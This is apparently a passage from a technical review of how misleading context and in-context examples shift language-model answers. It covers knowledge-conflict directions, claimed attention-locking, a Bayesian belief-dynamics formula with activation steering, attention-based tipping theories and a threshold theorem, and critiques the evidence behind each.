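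The researchers then copied internal values from a run with one instruction into a run with the other, to find which layers determined whether the model answered from the context or from stored knowledge. In each model, they found a single direction in one layer that controls this choice. A vector's position along a direction is one number, so the choice depends largely on that number. The same direction also worked in versions of the model without the special training, on prompts with no instruction about which source to use.

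In models that were good at the task, the two instructions produced two distinct values along this direction. The prompts contained only two instructions, so this result doesn't show that the model has only two states. The position along the direction can take any value in between, so the direction's existence is compatible with either a smooth or a sudden change of answer. An experimenter could test which occurs by moving the position in small steps and recording the log-odds of London against Paris at each one. An even more relevant test would be to add false sentences one at a time, without setting the position directly, and measure whether it shifts gradually or abruptly.

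### Changes from layer to layer

Some studies report sharp changes inside a model, but these occur from one layer to the next as the model processes a single prompt. Zhang and Lin compared the vector x with and without false text at every layer of three open models. They kept only questions where the false text switched a model's answer from the correct one to the false one. The correct answer's score fell sharply, mainly in the last fifth of the layers.

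They mainly asked how the false text lowers that score. Shrinking x alone would have no effect, because the formula divides by its length. The false text may instead dilute x by adding a large component unrelated to the correct answer. If this component is at right angles to x and r times as long, the correct answer's score falls to 1/√(1 + r²) of its original value. The score drops by 11% when r is 0.5 and by 29% when r is 1, so dilution would lower it smoothly. Alternatively, the false text could mainly turn x in a new direction without lengthening it.

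The length grew by about 2% in Llama-3.1-8B and stayed about the same or shrank slightly in the other two models, which is evidence against dilution as a general explanation. The change in x was nearly at right angles to the correct answer's vector, with average cosines between −0.06 and −0.15 (0 is a right angle and −1 is direct opposition). Zhang and Lin conclude that the models bypass the stored fact instead of suppressing it.

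That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles. For random vectors of the size Llama-3.1-8B uses, the cosine is typically within about 0.016 of zero, so even −0.06 is noticeably negative. In the simplest case of Zhang and Lin's approximation, a small negative cosine lowers the score, while a right angle would leave it unchanged. The data are therefore consistent with some direct suppression of the correct answer.

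In *HalluSAE*, a method for detecting hallucinations in Gemma-2-9B (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026), "phase transition" also refers to a change across layers. The method splits the residual stream into 131,072 features and measures the squared distance between an answer's features and the average for factual answers. The gap between hallucinated and factual answers stayed near zero until layer 22, grew 20.7-fold between layers 23 and 35, and then levelled off for the rest of the model's 42 layers.

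Every prompt passes through all 42 layers, however many false sentences it contains. The steep rise between layers 23 and 35 is therefore not evidence of a threshold in the amount of misleading text, which Chen and colleagues did not vary. Even across layers, the change is hardly a jump, since a 20.7-fold increase over 12 steps averages about 29% per layer.

### Does attention lock after enough text?

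In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of text given to six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They used questions from TruthfulQA, starting with no added text and then adding a new piece in each of 15 rounds. One series of texts was relevant and mostly accurate, with a few subtle errors. The paper describes the other series as misleading in one place and as factual but unrelated to the question in another, so those texts may not have contained any false claims about the answer.

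Wei and colleagues report that hallucinations and internal changes grew for five to seven rounds and then levelled off. They call this point an "attention-locking" threshold, beyond which errors resist correction. Its main sign is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's attention with and without the added text reaches about 0.69. For two distributions P and Q with average M, the divergence is:

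JS = ½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.693, if they don't overlap at all. The supposed threshold is therefore its maximum possible value. The divergence was already between 0.674 and 0.679 after the first round, at least 97% of the maximum, so the remaining rounds could hardly raise it further, whatever happened to the model's attention.

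The high starting value probably comes from how the researchers compared prompts of different lengths. They lined up the two attention distributions by position and filled the missing positions in the shorter one with values close to zero. Suppose a model always spreads its attention evenly over every token. This method gives a divergence of 0.53 when the prompt becomes ten times as long and 0.67 when it becomes a hundred times as long, even though the model still attends in the same way.

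Wei and colleagues also measured whether the ranking of positions by attention stayed the same. With the unrelated or misleading texts, the two models in each family (Qwen, Llama and Falcon) had identical values to four decimal places in every published round. Models in the same family have different weights but split text into the same tokens, so this measure seems to reflect the length of the prompt and not the model's behaviour. It approached zero as the prompts grew, which Wei and colleagues treat as the second sign of locking.

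One of their measures, the cosine distance between the final vectors with and without the added text, doesn't require this padding. In Llama3-8B with relevant text, the distance was 0.19 after one round, 0.24 after three and 0.21 after fifteen. Most of the change came with the first piece of text, and nothing distinctive happened between rounds five and seven.

The plateau in the error rate isn't convincing either. The models already gave wrong answers 78% to 96% of the time after one round, and the published table doesn't include a rate for the starting round. With the unrelated or misleading texts, every model reached 100% by round five, so the rate couldn't rise further. With relevant text, Llama3-8B's error rate was 90% after both the first round and the last.

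The scoring probably inflated these rates. It counted an answer as a hallucination if any one of three tests flagged it, and one test flagged any name or number in the answer that wasn't in the reference answers. All the published rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests a sample of 50 questions, although TruthfulQA has 817. At round nine, at least five of the six models had the same average similarity to the reference answers to four decimal places. That would be very unlikely if the program had scored only their answers, so it may have scored the prompt along with them. Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-1.5B also have identical results on all ten output measures at rounds seven and fifteen, which looks like a copying error.

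Wei and colleagues report a correlation of −0.66 between locking and how easily hallucinations could be corrected, but they don't describe trying to correct any. A simple test would be to add the same correction after two rounds of false text and after ten, using neutral text to keep the prompts the same length, and measure how far it lowers the log-odds of the false answer. If attention locks, the correction should lose much of its effect beyond a particular round. Researchers could also measure how much attention goes to the false sentences themselves, which avoids comparing positions in prompts of different lengths.

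## Can theory predict where the shift comes?

Switching off parts of a model can show which parts matter, but not how much misleading text it takes to change an answer. Predicting that amount requires a theory that calculates the switching point from quantities researchers can measure beforehand. One theory describes the model as weighing evidence, another derives sudden changes from the arithmetic of attention, and a third provides a general theorem about thresholds. These theories have been tested mostly on worked examples and generated text, not on false claims about facts, so applying them to misleading context requires some extrapolation.

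### Belief as accumulated evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a hypothesis after seeing evidence are the odds beforehand (the prior odds) multiplied by how much better the hypothesis explains the evidence than its rival does. With logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply this rule to a model that can either behave normally or adopt a pattern shown by N examples in its prompt:

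log-odds of the pattern = b + γN^(1 − α)

Here b is the prior log-odds (a in the earlier straight-line formula), and γ sets how much the examples count. If α were 0, every example would add the same amount of evidence. Earlier studies found that models learn less from each further example, following a power law, so α is above 0 and the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples.

Suppose b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, so that the log-odds are −6 + √N.

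| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of following the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 1 | 73% |
| 81 | 3 | 95% |

The switching point is 36 examples, and the probability rises from 10% to 90% between about 14 and 67. No single example changes it by more than about 2 percentage points, so the shift would look gradual to an experimenter who adds examples one at a time. But many experimenters double the number each time, which would make the same shift look like a sudden change after a long flat stretch. The probability stays at 4% or less with 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples, then reaches 12% at 16, 42% at 32 and 88% at 64.

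The axis also determines whether a stronger prior makes the shift more abrupt. The next table varies only the prior, with γ and α fixed.

| Prior log-odds | Switching point | Examples needed to go from 10% to 90% | Dose at 90% divided by dose at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 9 | 26 | 42 |
| −6 | 36 | 53 | 4.6 |
| −12 | 144 | 105 | 2.1 |

Doubling the prior log-odds quadruples the switching point. It also doubles the number of examples the transition spans, but makes the transition narrower on a logarithmic axis. In the straight-line formula, by contrast, the prior changes only the switching point.

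### Testing the Bayesian formula

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on five personas: a psychopath, a narcissist, a Machiavellian, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. In each example, a user asked whether the model would make a certain statement, and the reply was the "Yes" or "No" that the persona would give. After 0 to 128 such examples, the researchers asked a new question and read the model's probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly.

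They also changed the model's internal state, a technique called activation steering. To find a steering vector, they averaged the model's internal values after answers that matched the persona, and subtracted the average after answers that did not. They then added a multiple m of this vector at one layer while the model was running. The theory treats steering as a change to the prior, so the formula gains one term:

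log-odds = am + b + γN^(1 − α)

Setting the log-odds to zero gives the switching point:

N* = [−(am + b) / γ]^(1/(1 − α))

In the worked example, steering that adds 2 to the log-odds lowers the switching point from 36 examples to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. The curve moves sideways without changing shape when plotted against √N.

For each model and persona, Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to 725 average probabilities, one for each combination of 25 numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths. They held out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values was 0.98 for probabilities and 0.97 for switching points. The correlations were about as high for Gemma-2-9B, but for Qwen-2.5-7B the correlation for switching points was 0.91. The formula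 also fitted Llama-3.1-70B, which adopted the personas after only a few examples.

These results are good, but the held-out tests are fairly easy. The researchers had already fitted the formula to data from the same persona, with the same numbers of examples and slightly stronger and weaker steering, so they were interpolating rather than predicting a switch in a new task. Any S-shaped curve in roughly the right place would also correlate strongly with probabilities that run from near 0% to near 100%. The formula also works only for moderate steering. With very strong steering, the probability returned to about 50% even after many examples.

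Each fitted probability was an average over 100 random sequences of examples, and Bigelow and colleagues say that the formula is better suited to these averages than to the raw data. The fit therefore supports a smooth curve for the average, but not necessarily for a single conversation.

None of the tasks presents the model with false claims about the world. The closest is a test whose examples set a new convention for labelling financial news by swapping the meanings of "Positive", "Neutral" and "Negative". This convention contradicts what the model has learned about those words, and the model needed many more examples to adopt it than to adopt the personas, as expected if its prior was stronger.

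Each persona example also answers a different question, so it provides some new evidence about which pattern to follow. Ten statements that Néma is the capital of France all make the same claim, perhaps from the same source, and a careful reader would give the tenth very little weight. Researchers therefore can't reuse the values of γ and α from persona tests for false statements and would have to fit them again, using the log-odds of Néma against Paris instead of "Yes" against "No". They could steer with the direction that Minder, Du and colleagues found, which controls how much a model relies on its context.

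### Attention and the tipping token

In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) propose a theory of a different kind of shift, in which a model begins its response well and then starts producing false or harmful text. They reduce the model to a single attention head and represent each piece of text by a vector, where A is the prompt, B is good output and D is bad output.

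At each step, the head averages the vectors of all the tokens so far, giving more weight to those with a larger dot product with the latest one. It then scores each option by its dot product with this average and outputs the one with the highest score. Each time the head outputs B, the average moves closer to B. If B·D is greater than B·B, this brings the head closer to switching to D, because D scores higher than B in a context made up entirely of B.

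The formula for the number of B outputs before the first D is:

n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B)]

The formula sums over every item P in the prompt and rounds up the result. Its inputs are all dot products between the vectors for the prompt, the good output and the bad output, so n* is fixed before the response begins.

In Johnson and Huo's example, A is (0.383, −0.321), B is (0.820, 0) and D is (0.866, 0.5), with a third coordinate of zero omitted from each. The formula gives 2.65, which rounds up to 3, and the output is B, B, B, D, D and so on. The output switches because the prompt's share of the average falls from 100% to 41% after one B, 26% after two and 19% after three, and D overtakes B once the share drops below 21%.

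The average changes smoothly here, and the output jumps only because of greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, with only B and D to choose from, the probability of D would rise from 46% at the start to 50.1% after three Bs and would never exceed 51%, so the tipping point would be practically invisible.

In this theory, n* is the number of tokens or phrases the model generates after a fixed prompt before its output turns bad. It doesn't measure the amount of misleading context, so an n* of 3 means that the fourth output is bad, not that three false statements change the answer. Adding text to the prompt can still change n*, because the prompt is part of the formula. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, show that text aligned with D makes the output tip earlier and text aligned against D makes it tip later. They also show GPT-2 changing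 its answers about vaccines and self-harm depending on what the user had previously asked about the shape of the Earth. These are individual demonstrations, not a series of tests with increasing amounts of misleading context.

### Does one head stand for a whole model?

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six real models, with 124 to 410 million weights, and three subjects, for 18 cases in all. They took each vector from the next-to-last layer and averaged it over six typical good or bad phrases. The formula correctly predicted whether tipping was immediate or delayed in 16 cases, but always predicting an immediate tip would have been right in 13. The test doesn't show whether the formula correctly predicts the length of a delay.

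For immediate tips, the prediction and the observation are also nearly the same calculation. Johnson and Huo let the model generate one token and predicted an immediate tip if the resulting internal state already favoured D. They then recorded the tipping point as the first token at which the internal state favoured D. A more independent check compared the internal states with the meaning of the generated sentences, as judged by Claude and by hand. The two agreed on whether bad content appeared in 16 of 18 cases, and both disagreements involved negation. A sentence such as "The Earth is not flat" has an internal state close to that of "The Earth is flat", although it means the opposite. A theory of misleading context would need to handle negation, since corrections often negate a false claim.

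There is some reason to think the theory extends to whole models. Every layer of a transformer contains attention heads that compare vectors by their dot products. In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) removed GPT-2's feed-forward layers and then its normalisation steps, which rescale the vectors, and the output still tipped into repetition. In *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025) used GPT-2's weights to calculate which token each head should favour. Switching off the heads that best matched these calculations shifted the output probabilities as they expected.

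Huo and Johnson have also derived a version for any number of layers, in which D again takes the lead when the prompt's share of the final vector falls below a fixed level. Extra layers delay tipping by bringing in more of the prompt. How long they delay it depends on how widely attention is spread. If attention concentrates on a few tokens, about five layers largely determine the result, but if it stays evenly spread, every added layer delays tipping further, without limit. This version correctly classified 19 of 21 cases as immediate or delayed, across seven models of up to 12 billion weights.

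The objections are more serious for factual conflicts than for repetition. Huo and Johnson derive the formula without the feed-forward layers, where much factual recall seems to happen, so it omits the main source of stored knowledge. The tests partly restore this knowledge because they take the vectors from complete models. The formula also leaves out normalisation, which matters because it rescales the vectors, and B·D can exceed B·B only if D is longer than B. Huo and Johnson themselves refer to the "massive over-simplifications" of the single-head version. Heads in real models also affect one another, as Li, Chen and Tong found when removing ten heads together had a smaller effect than removing three.

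A later formula by the same two physicists, in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026), comes closer to describing a shift caused by context. It tracks the quantity x = C·(D − B), where C represents the whole conversation so far. The output is good while x is negative and bad once x is positive. An experimenter could add false sentences to the prompt one at a time, calculate x after each, and check whether the answer switches when x crosses zero.

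### A threshold theorem

The third theory predicts abrupt shifts outright. Chang, Kaya and Chang (2025), in *Unified Cognitive Consciousness Theory*, describe a language model as a store of unconscious patterns, which examples, documents or instructions in the prompt can activate. Despite the name, the theory is about which pattern wins and doesn't depend on any claim that models are conscious. Its central quantity is the anchoring strength:

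S = ρ − d − log k

The density ρ is high when the model represents the examples in the prompt similarly to one another. The distance between the model's answer without examples and the pattern in the examples is d, and the number of examples is k. According to the theorem, S has a critical value, S_c. If S is clearly below S_c, the model follows the new pattern no more often than chance, and if S is clearly above it, the model follows the pattern about as well as it can. The width of the transition is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the amount of evidence, so quadrupling the evidence would halve the width.

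One demonstration resembles a knowledge conflict. After two examples that used a minus sign for addition, such as 2 − 3 = 5, four commercial models all gave 23 for 15 − 8. With the examples 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20, which fit either adding the numbers or subtracting them and multiplying by ten, two models gave 23 and two gave 70. Chang and colleagues conclude that S was above the threshold S_c in the first case and close to it in the second. But they inferred this from the models' answers, so S can't explain those answers.

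Their main experiment does measure ρ and d separately from the outcome, using the internal states of Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion weights. The model added two-digit numbers in base 10, base 8 or base 9 after seeing different numbers of examples. The table shows the measurements and how many examples it took for accuracy to reach 50% and 90%.

| Base | ρ | d | ρ − d | Examples for 50% | Examples for 90% |
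|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.69 | 15.17 | −2.48 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 9.67 | 12.14 | −2.47 | 1.83 | 2.31 |
| 9 | 9.62 | 12.10 | −2.48 | 2.91 | 3.84 |

These results contradict the formula, although Chang and colleagues present them as confirmation. The difference ρ − d is practically the same for all three bases, so the formula predicts the same threshold for each, but the measured thresholds vary tenfold. They also propose that the threshold is proportional to d/ρ, but that ratio varies by only about 5%, too little to explain the tenfold range.

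The paper defines d as 1 minus a cosine, which can't exceed 2, yet reports values from 12 to 15. Its definition of S subtracts log k, which would make success less likely with more examples, but the curves fitted to the data add it. With the plus sign, the odds of success are proportional to the number of examples, so raising the success rate from 50% to 90% should take nine times as many. In the experiment it took between 1.3 and 2.3 times as many, so the transitions were sharper than the formula allows, at least on a logarithmic axis.

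The theory is no better at predicting the width of the transition. In the proof, n is the number of examples, which suggests that the transition should be narrowest in base 9, where the model needed the most examples. Measured in examples, it was widest there, at 3.74, compared with 2.05 in base 8 and 1.21 in base 10. (The 1.21 can't be the range from 10% to 90%, since base 10 reached 90% with only 0.64 examples.) This comparison is loose because the theorem expresses the width in units of S. But without a measured value of S_c or of the constants in the proof, no one can calculate a switching point or a width before seeing the data.

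### Where the predictions differ

| | Bayesian formula | Attention theory | Threshold theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching point | Rises steeply with the strength of the prior | Comes when the average of the text so far favours D | Comes when S passes S_c |
| Transition width | Grows with the prior if measured in examples | Zero under greedy decoding, wider at higher temperatures | Shrinks as 1/√n |
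| Hysteresis | None, because order does not matter | Possible through the model's own output | Predicted, but S contains no history |

The Bayesian formula fits the finding of Li, Zhou and colleagues that better-known facts can take more copies of a false sentence to overturn. It also implies that enough copies should overturn any answer, because the evidence grows without limit as long as γ is positive and α is below 1. But Hu, Luo and colleagues found answers that never changed in up to 1,000 repetitions, which the attention theory can explain more naturally. Since the head takes an average, repeating a sentence moves the average towards that sentence's vector but never beyond it. If that vector still favours the true answer, no number of copies will change the model's answer.

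No published test of transition width can yet distinguish between the theories for factual conflicts. Distinguishing them would require separate dose curves for facts the model knows well and facts it knows less well. If stronger knowledge widens the transition in proportion to √N*, as in the worked example, that would support the Bayesian formula with α near 0.5. If the width stays the same, each false statement adds a constant amount.

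The Bayesian formula predicts the reverse of hysteresis, if it holds for prompts that mix examples for and against a pattern. Bigelow and colleagues tested it only on prompts in which every example favoured the pattern. Their derivation counts the examples for and against, ignoring their order, and discounts the difference according to the total number. In the worked example, 81 examples in favour would raise the log-odds to 3, and 21 examples against would then bring them back below zero. Undoing the shift would therefore take fewer examples than the 36 that first caused it. The medical cases studied by Feng, Lu and colleagues give some support to the idea that order matters little, because models that had seen the same findings in two different orders ended with very similar probabilities.

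Chang and colleagues predict hysteresis, but their evidence comes from further training. Training Phi-4 on base 8 or 9 reduced its accuracy in the other bases by 15% to 29%, while training it on base 10 reduced it by only 2% to 5%. These results show that some training interferes more than other training, but they aren't evidence of hysteresis, because the training changed the weights and no one added context and then withdrew it.

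In the attention theory, hysteresis would come from the model's own replies. Once the model has produced D, that D becomes part of the text it averages over, and in Johnson and Huo's example each further D makes the next one more likely. Jeripity Venkata's results are compatible with this, since most models followed a false sentence less often after stating their own answer. The theory implies that a model that has already answered "Néma" should need more corrections than one that has read the same false statements without replying.
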